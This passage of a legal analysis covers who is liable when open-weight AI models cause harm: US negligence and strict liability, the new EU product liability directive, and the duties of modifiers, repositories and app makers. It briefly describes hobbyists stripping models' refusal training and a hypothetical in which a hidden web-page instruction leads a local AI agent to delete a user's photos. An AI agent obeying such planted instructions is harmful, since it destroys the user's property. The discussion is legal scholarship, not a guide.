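The family also has to show that the developer's mistake caused the harm. That is hard if the only mistake was weak refusal training, because better training probably wouldn't have stopped an attacker who could remove it. So the family has to argue that the developer should have taken a precaution that would still have worked after the download, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or should have delayed or withheld the model. Jurors may readily agree that a company should have trained its model better but hesitate to find that it should have kept a useful model from everyone.

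### Does the crime break the chain?

The attacker's crime is often a weak defense for the developer. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) covers conduct that is negligent partly because someone else is likely to act in a certain way. If that person does act that way, the defendant can still be liable, even if the act is a crime. For example, a building manager who leaves a master key on an unattended desk is careless because a thief might use it, so the manager can't escape liability by blaming a thief who does.

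The same reasoning applies to the model. If a careful developer would have held it back because criminals might use it to break into networks, the risk of a break-in is what made the release careless. However, the harm has to match the danger the developer was careless about. If the developer skipped its tests for biological weapons but tested hacking properly, the family can't use the skipped tests to win a case about hacking. The family must also first prove duty, breach and factual cause, and Section 449 doesn't help with those.

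Of these steps, factual cause will probably defeat the most claims, because nearly every victim of an unknown attacker will struggle to prove which model the attacker used and that no other model would have worked. Some claims, especially those for purely financial loss, may fail earlier for lack of a duty, but a victim with a physical injury has a good argument that the developer owed one.

### The case for strict liability

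Some scholars argue that victims should not have to prove carelessness. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, that companies create too much risk because other people bear part of the cost. If companies had to pay for the harm their systems cause, they would consider that cost when deciding what to build and release. Renee Henson, whose work Ramakrishnan cites, defends strict liability for catastrophic harms. Both Weil and Henson draw on the law of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting.

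Ramakrishnan first objects to a general rule that would make developers pay for every misuse. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Another model makes it much easier to send large numbers of emails, which helps a criminal spread malicious software to more computers. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable in either case just for making the model available, and he thinks virtually no court would adopt such a rule.

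Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would discourage useful releases, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. The classic reply comes from an English court, which reasoned in 1880 that if a dangerous machine can't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. But that reasoning holds only if the machine's owner collects most of its benefits. A developer that gives its model away collects very few of them, so Ramakrishnan's argument is especially strong for open weights.

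Weil answers that governments should reward beneficial AI development with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change decisions about particular abilities. A developer that faced strict liability for hacking would still have a reason to make its model worse at security work, however large its grant.

Liability for misuse would also be hard to insure. People can misuse a general-purpose model in more ways than a developer can foresee, so insurers would struggle to set a price. Ramakrishnan points to *O'Neil v. Crane*, a 2012 California case in which the court refused to hold makers of non-defective parts liable for other companies' defective products, partly because it doubted that the parts makers could insure against such unpredictable risks.

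The programming tutor and the email model are good arguments against a general rule of strict liability, but they don't refute a narrower rule that would apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. That rule would not cover the ability to send email quickly.

Even this version faces obstacles in court. Judges have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The American Law Institute explains this for guns by saying that the danger lies in improper use, not in the sale. The current Restatement also excludes activities in common use from strict liability, and releasing powerful models will become more common as more developers learn to build them. In the anthrax case, Justice Wells dissented because he preferred strict liability to negligence, but even he would not have extended it to the general public.

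A legislature could remove these obstacles, but it would have to decide which abilities the law covers. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that can attack a power grid by itself belongs in the same category as one that finds flaws in complicated software, or one that finds flaws only in simple programs. These models differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, which courts already consider in negligence cases. Once many dangerous models are available, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers.

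His last objection is that a company can't lose more than it owns, even if it goes bankrupt, so strict liability gives it little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost many times that amount. In one of his examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion can choose among three safety programs to reduce the risk of a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns show the cost of each program plus the expected loss, first for a developer under strict liability, which can lose only its $5 billion, and then for society.

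| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer saves money by choosing the basic program, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to do more, because a careful company can avoid liability altogether. On his figures, this works only if a court would accept the advanced program as reasonable care. The developer then pays $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, which is cheaper than choosing the basic program. If the court would insist on the comprehensive program, complying costs $200 million, and the developer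 still saves money by choosing the basic program and risking bankruptcy.

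## What does the European Union's new product liability law change?

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), people injured by a business's defective software will no longer have to prove that anyone was careless or argue about whether software is a product, even if the business gives the software away. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any business, and it doesn't cover money lost to fraud. The new rules start on December 9, 2026, so no court has applied them yet. Some answers about downloaded weights are explicit in the directive, but others can only be inferred from it.

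### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national law, so each of the 27 member states has to pass its own version by December 9, 2026. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, according to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

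*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law implementing the directive on October 8 and the official gazette published it on October 27, while Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4. Some countries will almost certainly be late. Victims there will have to sue under the old national law, though judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

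The new rules cover products that a business places on the market (supplies in the EU for the first time) after December 8. The original text read "after 9 December." Because the old rules cover only products from before December 9, neither set of rules would have covered a product launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

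### One model, four suppliers

Suppose a man in Munich asks a model how much of his heart medicine to take. The model recommends a dangerously high dose, and taking it puts him in the hospital. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, however careful its maker was. A court would consider how the supplier presents the model and how people are likely to use it. A warning that the model makes mistakes would not by itself make a defective model safe.

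If the court finds the model defective, who has to pay depends on how the man got it:

| How he got the model | Who is liable under the directive | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A company's hosted chatbot | The company | Text |
| Free weights from a company that sells related services | Probably the company | Inference |
| Free, fully open-source weights from volunteers with no business | Nobody | Text |
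| The volunteers' weights inside a paid app | The app maker | Text |

The hosted chatbot is the easiest case. The European Union says in recital 13, one of the introductory notes that help courts interpret the law's articles, that software is a product whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product.

It is a little less certain that downloaded weights count as software, because the directive doesn't define the term. The German government's bill to implement the directive, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), notes that this leaves the law open to new technology. Recital 13 lists AI systems as software but excludes mere information, such as e-books and source code. A court would probably treat weights as software, especially if the developer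 supplies them with the code to run them. Weights determine what the program does, and the recital addresses the damage software can cause when it runs. A developer could still argue that weights are only a file of numbers that does nothing until a program loads them.

The main question for a company that gives its weights away is whether it does so "in the course of a commercial activity." Under Article 4(7), this can include supplying a product free of charge. Recital 14 gives two clear examples of commercial supply: charging a price, and taking personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. It doesn't mention companies that publish a free model to attract customers to a paid service, but recital 26 includes free products in a sponsoring campaign, which is a similar practice. Januschewsky, who is about to release his own app, also thinks the business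 context matters more than the product being free, though he isn't sure.

The exemption is harder to apply to some suppliers. Recital 14 presumes that nonprofits supply open-source software non-commercially, but a nonprofit that sells support contracts might not qualify. A volunteer group that requires an email address before each download could also lose the exemption if it uses the addresses for marketing.

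Article 2(2) exempts open-source software that was "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity, so a company that sells software written by volunteers could argue that it is exempt. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since recital 14 applies the directive to software supplied for a price. Courts will probably look at how the defendant supplied the software.

If the man's model came from genuine volunteers, he can still sue them for carelessness under national law, which the directive leaves in place. That law differs from country to country, and the EU has withdrawn a proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026) discusses this gap with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Article 8(5) of the product liability directive allows, but doesn't require, states to create compensation funds for people who have nobody to sue under it.

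An app maker that puts the volunteers' weights in a paid app can be liable under recital 15 for a defect in the weights, even though the volunteers are not. The German bill states the volunteers' exemption in the law itself. Holding the app maker liable makes sense because it chose the model, could have tested it and earns money from it. It probably can't recover the cost from the volunteers under the directive, since Article 14 allows such claims only against others who are liable.

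If the weights came from a company instead, the man could claim his full loss from either the company or the app maker. The company would avoid liability if it proved that the app's design had caused the defect, for instance because the app maker had told the model never to recommend seeing a doctor.

The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* describes an exemption that Parliament had proposed for small software companies when another business would be liable. The final text only lets these companies agree with the app maker that it won't seek repayment from them, and the injured person can still sue either one.

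An app maker may be liable for a model even if it doesn't supply the weights. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. The television maker remains liable for defects in that app. By the same reasoning, the maker of a program advertised as including a particular model is probably liable for that model. Under recital 18, however, a maker doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it possible or recommending certain brands. The maker of a general-purpose runner that opens whatever file the user chooses should therefore carry much less responsibility.

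### Are weights under a restrictive license open source?

Open-weight models probably don't count as free and open-source software under the new law, although the only guidance is in recital 14. It describes such software as having source code that is shared openly, under a license that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve it. A license that forbids military use or excludes large companies doesn't give everyone those freedoms. Most developers of open-weight models also keep the training code and data private, so even weights under a permissive license may not qualify. A court could read the definition more broadly, since the recital doesn't specifically mention weights.

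The directive covers only products that someone supplies or uses in the course of business, so the license matters less than it might seem. A university that publishes weights for research use only may not qualify for the open-source exemption, but it can still avoid liability under Article 11(1)(a) by proving that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service. A company that publishes weights to promote its business is probably liable no matter how open its license is.

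Article 15 also makes any disclaimer of liability in the license useless against an injured person who has a claim under the directive.

### When the developer can no longer update a copy

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it placed the product on the market. For example, a toaster company isn't responsible for a cord that a mouse chewed later. Article 11(2) removes this defense for some defects in products that are still within the "manufacturer's control," including software defects and missing updates that were necessary for safety.

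Article 4(5) defines that control broadly. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. It also has control over changes and added components that it makes or supplies, or allows others to make or supply.

Suppose the dose was correct when the company released the model in 2027, but doctors lowered the recommended dose in 2029. A company that hosts the model can correct the answer for everyone. According to Recital 51, the directive doesn't require updates, but if the company leaves the old answer in place and someone is injured, it probably can't use the defense.

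A company whose model the man downloaded in 2027 has a better argument. Its model was safe on release, and the company can't change the copy on his computer. Whether it still has control depends on what "the ability to supply" an update means. The man's lawyer would point out that the company could post corrected weights to a repository, and that the article doesn't require an ability to install them. The company would reply that it has no connection to his copy, and that new weights would replace the model rather than update it.

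Under Recital 51, a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if it can't control whether the update is supplied or installed, for example because the owner doesn't install it. A developer that posts a correction should therefore be safe from claims over old copies that users kept. A developer that still maintains the model but posts nothing has a weaker defense. One that has abandoned the model probably no longer controls it, and so probably isn't responsible for new defects. These conclusions about developers are inferences, and courts may disagree about where control ends.

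Developers are still liable for defects that were present from the start, even after they lose control of the model. If training left a model with a tendency to encourage self-harm, the developer usually remains liable for ten years after placing it on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

These rules perversely encourage developers to give up control of their models after release. An app maker that can update a model automatically is responsible for its safety for longer than a developer that publishes weights and has no further involvement, even though the app's users are better protected.

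A developer may also have a defense for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, even if the developer didn't have it. Member states can keep or drop parts of this defense. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine that are keeping it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out. The defense will probably seldom help with dangers for which researchers have already published tests. Under recital 32, a maker also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior, so a developer can't defend itself by saying that a model's answer surprised it.

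### When someone else changes the model

Article 8(2) treats a person who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer if the change was outside the original maker's control and the person then supplies the modified product or puts it into service commercially. Product safety rules may define what counts as substantial. If they don't, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

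Shrinking a model to fit on a gaming card usually wouldn't meet both conditions. Removing its refusal training clearly increases the risk and arguably changes its performance, but a careful developer will have foreseen this and tested a version without refusals. On a literal reading, that foresight could prevent the change from counting as substantial. A court might avoid this odd result by deciding that the developer must have planned for the change, not only foreseen it.

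A second difficulty is that an open license expressly lets everyone modify the weights. Under Article 4(5), a change is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, so a victim could argue that the developer is liable for every altered version because it consented to all of them in advance. The German bill strengthens this argument, because it applies the rule on substantial modification only to people who act without the manufacturer's consent.

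That argument probably goes too far. Under Recital 18, failing to prohibit an added component isn't the same as consenting to it, and granting a general license doesn't inform the developer of any particular change. But a license gives permission, which is more than failing to prohibit, so the question is open. Even if the license counts as consent, a company that sells a modified model under its own name can still be liable as a manufacturer under the ordinary definition.

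People who modify a model only for private use are not liable under Article 8(2), because they neither supply it to anyone nor use it commercially. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result for free, outside any business, is probably not liable under it either.

If a private clinic retrains a model for use on its patients, an injured patient could argue that the clinic is the model's manufacturer, even if the model has never left the clinic's server. Under recital 39, a substantially modified product counts as new, and a business puts a new product into service when it uses it for the first time without having supplied it to anyone. Using an unmodified model internally shouldn't make a business the manufacturer, and Januschewsky reaches the same conclusion about an accountant who writes letters with ChatGPT.

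A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This is fairly easy to prove when someone replaces a bicycle's brakes and the frame breaks. But fine-tuning can alter numbers throughout a model, so a modifier may not be able to identify an unaffected part. Testing the original model for the same defect would be more useful, since finding it there would suggest that the modifier didn't cause it.

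### When a criminal is involved

Article 13(1) prevents a court from reducing a company's liability because someone else also contributed to the damage. Suppose a man runs an AI agent on his laptop, and a criminal hides an instruction on a web page that makes the agent delete his family photos. If the agent is defective because it is too easy to trick this way, its maker owes him the full loss. Only his own carelessness, such as ignoring a security update, could reduce the amount.

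The death of the patient after the attack on a hospital's network is a harder case. The directive protects any injured person, including bystanders, so the patient need not have used the model. But the family has to show that the model was defective because it helped a criminal. Under recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances," such as misuse by a distracted machine operator or a child. Breaking into a hospital's computers does not easily fit that description. The family could argue that the public is entitled to expect models not to carry out cyberattacks for strangers, but the text offers little support for this. A claim for carelessness under national law may be more promising, as it is in the United States.

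### Proving the claim

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Under Recital 42, the evidence a company can be ordered to disclose includes documents it has to create by organizing what it already has, such as a summary of thousands of test results. According to Freeman and colleagues, Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order such documents, while Finland's limits orders to how a company presents existing evidence.

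Either side can ask the court to order the other to disclose evidence. If the only record of a conversation with a downloaded model is on the injured person's computer, the developer can request it this way.

A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

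If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This is easier than proving a high degree of probability, which national courts often require. Under Recital 48, which gives AI as an example, victims don't have to explain how a system works. The company can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

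Developers of open-weight models have a fair argument that proving how often a model gives dangerous answers is not excessively difficult, since the victim's expert can download the model and test it. The argument is weaker when the dispute is about why the model gave one particular answer, which even its developer may be unable to explain. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties," which could help victims there.

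### What a victim can recover

Only people can claim under the directive, not companies, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if medically recognized |
| Damaged property | Yes, unless used only for work |
| Deleted or corrupted files | Yes, unless used for work |
| Stolen savings, with no other damage | No |
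| A hospital's lost revenue | No |
| Privacy violations or discrimination | No, unless they lead to a listed kind of damage |

The man in Munich can recover his medical costs and lost wages, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. The retired teacher who lost her savings to a fake bank email gets nothing under the directive, even if she could prove which model wrote the email. Senator Blackburn's complaint about fabricated criminal allegations wouldn't qualify either, because the directive doesn't cover harm to reputation. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

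The law covers damage to files more narrowly than damage to objects. It covers a laptop that its owner uses for both work and private life, but not a file used for both. The owner of deleted family photos also has no financial loss to claim if a free backup exists.

The directive makes small claims easier for the losses it covers. Januschewsky notes that victims of property damage will no longer have to bear the first €500 themselves. The German bill also removes the overall limit on what a manufacturer can owe for personal injuries.

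### Older models and foreign developers

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B all came out before December 9, 2026, so the old rules probably still apply to them. The more natural reading of the law is that a developer places a model on the market once, when it first publishes the weights, because every later download is a copy of the same file. This isn't completely certain, because downloads could be treated like physical goods, which reach the market one item at a time. A toaster first sold in 2027 falls under the new rules even if its design is ten years old. If each download were likewise a separate product, old weights would come under the new rules the next time someone downloaded them.

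It is disputed whether the old rules cover software. In slides for the law firm Osborne Clarke, Kaufmann concludes that they don't, because software isn't a movable object. On that view, someone injured by an unmodified 2026 model would need a different kind of claim, such as one for carelessness.

The new rules can apply to an old model when it becomes part of a new product. If a paid app launched in 2027 contains weights from 2025, its maker can be liable for defects in those weights. A substantially modified product also counts as new, which starts a new ten-year period.

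When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the directive also lets the victim sue the importer. An importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. For a toaster, this is usually a European company that orders a shipment. If a woman in Lyon downloads weights from a Chinese developer's page, there may be no importer. She isn't one, because she doesn't supply the weights to anyone, and the developer may have placed the model on the EU market itself by offering it to people there. A European company that was the first to supply the weights commercially in the EU would be an importer, but it would be a distributor if the weights were already available there. The directive doesn't address downloads specifically, so how these rules apply to them is inference.

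Her other options are not much better. A foreign developer may have appointed a representative in the EU, who would also be liable. If there is no importer or representative, she can sue a "fulfilment service provider," but such a provider must offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. That definition fits a parcel warehouse much better than a website that stores model weights.

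As a last resort, she can ask a distributor to identify either a liable party in the EU or its own distributor. A distributor that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable. Naming the Chinese developer may not be enough, because the developer is neither in the EU nor a distributor under the directive's definitions. A repository could become liable this way, but only if it supplies the weights commercially and is more than an intermediary. She can still sue the developer, but she may have to collect the money in China.

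## What do modifiers, repositories and app makers answer for?

Modifiers, repositories and app makers can each be liable for their own part in the harm, but repositories are much better protected. American law shields repositories from most claims over what users upload, and European law shields them until they learn that an upload is illegal.

Suppose a company publishes a chat model that refuses to write extreme fasting plans. A hobbyist removes the refusals and uploads the modified model to a repository. A free chat program offers this version in its menu. A diet company finds it there and builds it into a coaching app that runs on customers' phones. A woman with a history of anorexia asks the app for a fasting plan, follows it and ends up in the hospital with heart damage.

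| Party | What it could know | What it could have done | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | People can remove refusals cheaply | Test the model without refusals, warn, or withhold it | Customers for its other services |
| Hobbyist | Exactly which safeguard is gone | Keep the altered model private | Usually nothing |
| Repository | The model's description and users' complaints | Restrict or remove the upload | Fees for accounts and computing |
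| Maker of the chat program | Which models its menu offers | Leave this one out, or add a filter | Often nothing |
| Diet company | Who its customers are and what they ask | Test the model on those questions | Subscriptions |

### The hobbyist who removed the refusals

The hobbyist knew most about the danger, but product liability probably doesn't apply to someone who gives a model away as a pastime, so the woman would have to sue for negligence. She could argue that some of the strangers who used the model were bound to be vulnerable. The hobbyist could reply that novelists and researchers have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse, and that the diet company should never have offered this one to dieters. A jury might well blame both the hobbyist and the company. If the hobbyist had sold the model, the woman could also bring a product liability claim.

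The victim also has to show that the alteration contributed to the harm. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose running the same tests on the original and the altered model. If only the altered model gives the harmful answer, its modifier is liable. If the original already gives that answer in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer is liable. If both contributed, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

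Suppose the original model writes a dangerous fasting plan in 2 of 1,000 attempts and the altered version does so in 600. The alteration then accounts for nearly all of the risk. An expert can compare the two by downloading the original and copying the altered version from the woman's phone. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary archive of original models to make such comparisons easier.

The test is less useful for deciding whether the developer was careless, because a model with good refusal training will nearly always pass, even if anyone can remove that training in an afternoon. Hacker and Holweg accept that a developer's duties can include guarding against foreseeable alteration and misuse, so a pass for the original model doesn't necessarily end the case against its developer.

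Modifiers can also do damage by accident. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry study in which certain fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content. A modifier who never repeats the original safety tests won't notice such a change, and a jury could find that skipping the tests was careless.

### When an alteration protects the original developer

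American states disagree about whether a manufacturer is liable after somebody else removes a safety feature. New York's rule comes from *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic molding machine and a worker's hand was caught inside. The manufacturer knew about the alteration but still won, because New York doesn't require manufacturers to design safety features that nobody can get around. By the same reasoning, a model's developer has a strong defense when a hobbyist deliberately removes the model's refusals, even if that was predictable.

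The defense is weaker if the safety feature was badly designed. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) described a machine for digging post holes whose plastic shield kept breaking. Its owner, a grape farmer, threw the shield away and didn't buy a $40 replacement. The machine later caught a 16-year-old girl's jacket and tore off her arm. A jury awarded her $8.8 million and assigned 30% of the fault to the farmer and 67% to the companies that had made, distributed and sold the machine. New York's highest court upheld the verdict because the jury could find that the shield had failed during foreseeable use. One judge dissented, arguing that the machine had been safe until the farmer battered and discarded the shield.

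The woman could compare refusal training to that flimsy shield, but the hobbyist removed the training on purpose, which is closer to the hole in the safety gate. *Hoover* would be more useful to a patient whose clinic had accidentally weakened a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless appointment letters. In that case, the safeguard fails during a use the developer encourages, and the developer could have tested for that failure.

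New York also makes an exception for products that manufacturers purposely build to work without a safety feature. The woman could point out that developers publish weights partly so that people can change them, but the developer would answer that it never meant anyone to run the model without refusals. That argument succeeded for the maker of a meat grinder, according to Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case*. A worker's colleagues had removed the guard, and the court found no evidence that the maker had intended the grinder to run without it.

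A developer may also have to warn people about altered versions, since New York courts allow claims over missing warnings even after a substantial modification. Quimbee's *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* summarizes a case about a meat grinder without its guard, in which the jury assigned 5% of the liability to the manufacturer and 95% to the employer. Even a small share can matter, because in some states a victim can collect the full amount from any liable defendant. But nobody has to warn of an obvious danger, and a diet company that picks a model advertised as having no refusals would struggle to argue that it didn't know the risk.

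Other states may be less favorable to developers. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* quotes comments in the Restatement on product liability under which a manufacturer can be liable for foreseeable alterations to its product. A court that follows those comments would give much more weight to how easily people can remove a model's refusals.

North Carolina's statute *Alteration or modification of product* protects a manufacturer from liability if someone else's later alteration was a proximate cause of the injury (roughly, a cause close enough to justify liability). The protection doesn't apply if the alteration followed the manufacturer's instructions or had its "express consent." The woman could argue, as a victim could under the EU directive, that an open license gives this consent. If a court agreed, developers with the most permissive licenses would have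 the least protection.

A lawsuit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI may lead to a ruling on some of these points. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reports that new plaintiffs have joined the case, alleging that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. Stability AI is best known for Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone can download. If the images came from altered copies of the model, Stability AI would have an obvious reason to blame whoever altered them.

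### When a business builds the model into a product

The woman's easiest claim is against the diet company. It chose the model, and because it sold her the app, it can't argue that the release was non-commercial. It may still want to recover the cost from others further up the supply chain, but the law on component suppliers limits how far it can do so.

Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), a company that supplies a sound component isn't liable merely because another company used it to make a defective product. Otherwise a switch maker would have to study the design of every appliance that contains one of its switches. A supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into the product, and this made the product defective and caused the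 injury.

This rule should protect the original developer, which had no part in the diet app and published a model that refused to write fasting plans. The developer would have less protection if its engineers had helped the diet company adapt the model. The altered model is arguably defective in itself, but the rule covers commercial suppliers, so it doesn't help the woman much against a hobbyist.

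*Ramos* also shows where the protection stops. Flavio Ramos worked in a metal foundry and developed a lung disease, which he blamed on fumes and dust from the defendants' materials. The defendants argued that they had only supplied ingredients for somebody else's products. The court rejected this defense because the materials themselves had allegedly injured him while he used them as the defendants intended.

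Many AI apps do little more than pass a model's answers to the user. If an unmodified model recommends a dangerous drug dose in such an app, the model's developer is in much the same position as the foundry's suppliers. The component rule helps the developer more when the app causes the problem, for instance by giving the model another patient's records.

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the same body of law to suggest how courts might divide responsibility. The factors include each party's expertise, its part in the harm, whether it should have foreseen the use, and the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient. In this case, the factors mostly point to the diet company. A developer can't test its model for every possible business, but a company that sells diets should know that some of its customers will have eating disorders.

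In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma propose that businesses have a "duty to inquire" before adopting an open model, and that this duty grow with the risk. For a low-risk use, a business would only have to read the basic documentation, while a high-risk use would require a more thorough evaluation of the model. Ignoring a publicly documented problem could count as negligence. They don't want every user to have to inspect the weights, because that would put open models at a disadvantage against closed ones, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

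This is a sensible standard, but it depends on the documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, the page that describes a model, but only 376 of the cards had fields specifically about safety. Many safety sections gave a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without explaining what the developer had tested. More popular models were no better documented than others.

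Altered models often have even less documentation. Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who document generative models on open platforms and found no clear norm for who should describe biases, unintended uses or the risks of a particular setting. The developer can't foresee every alteration, and the modifier may assume that the original model card is enough. So if a business finds nothing alarming on a model's card, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

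### Why repositories are hard to sue

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The hobbyist's weights probably count as such information, and the statute usually blocks claims that a repository should have taken something down. The immunity normally applies even after someone complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied it even though the victim had told the company about false posts. The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims.

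The woman could instead try suing the repository as the distributor of a defective product. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court let a customer sue Amazon over an exploding laptop battery that another company had sold on Amazon's site. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the customer's payment and shipped it, and the court held that Section 230 didn't protect those activities. A repository also stores and delivers what people download. But it supplies only information that others uploaded, and it usually charges nothing for the download, so the woman's case would be much weaker than the one against Amazon.

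A repository is more exposed to liability when it does more than store files. Hugging Face, for example, lets people try some models on its website. If a repository runs a model on its own computers, a victim can argue that the repository helped create the output, and Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own content. The repository can also filter those outputs.

In July 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) described a European watchdog's investigation, which found that seven of nine top image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt and that only 3% of tools had any moderation. *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) said the finding applied to most of the site's models. Nine tools are too few to support that claim about a site with well over a million models, but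 they show that people could easily find tools for abuse there.

Hugging Face can act quickly, as it did with the model trained on 4chan posts, but the watchdog's results suggest that its enforcement is uneven. Chae and colleagues recommend that repositories remove, hide or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse, and make users acknowledge the risks before downloading a model.

European law gives complaints more weight. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service isn't liable for illegal material a user stores there, provided it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly after finding out. The service has to give people a way to report illegal material, but governments can't require it to monitor everything. A repository that ignores a clear complaint can therefore lose its protection, though the victim still needs a claim under another law.

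It can be hard to tell whether a complaint about a model is clear enough. An abusive photograph may be obviously illegal, but an image model can make both advertisements and abusive pictures. A complaint would be stronger if the model's page advertised an illegal use, or if the complaint included outputs that the repository could reproduce.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box if it failed to act after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle should apply to companies that make generative models available. They also want legislators to give AI hosts and app providers duties similar to those in the Digital Services Act, including some moderation and public reporting.

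### Defaults, warnings and permissions in local apps

The maker of a local app sets its default behavior. In *Garcia*, the judge let product liability claims proceed over design choices such as the lack of age checks. A company that sells a local app could face similar claims, while a volunteer who writes a free one would more likely face a negligence claim.

One such decision is which models to offer. A program that opens any file the user selects is a general tool, and its maker may know nothing about the file. The chat program in the example, however, listed the altered model in its own menu. Its maker could have read the model's description and left the model out, or at least listed an ordinary version first. Few users look beyond the first suggestion, so a jury could reasonably expect the maker to choose it with some care.

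App makers may also have to warn about models they didn't make. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier’s Duty to Warn* explains that a component supplier generally has to warn only about its own component, not the product that contains it. But the US Supreme Court adopted a broader rule in a 2019 case about navy equipment that needed asbestos parts to work as intended. According to SCOTUSblog's *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realize this.

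A program for running models is useless without a model, so it resembles the navy equipment in that respect. But it can run thousands of different models, most of them harmless in ordinary use. The comparison therefore works best for a program that comes set up for one model with a known hazard. The rule also applies only in maritime law, though other courts could borrow its reasoning.

Age checks are harder to enforce in a local program than on a website. The program can ask for a birth date or use the age setting on a family's phone, but it may have no server to verify the answer, and a determined teenager can install a different program. A court would probably not expect a perfect check, but it might expect more from an app that plays romantic characters than from a tool for programmers.

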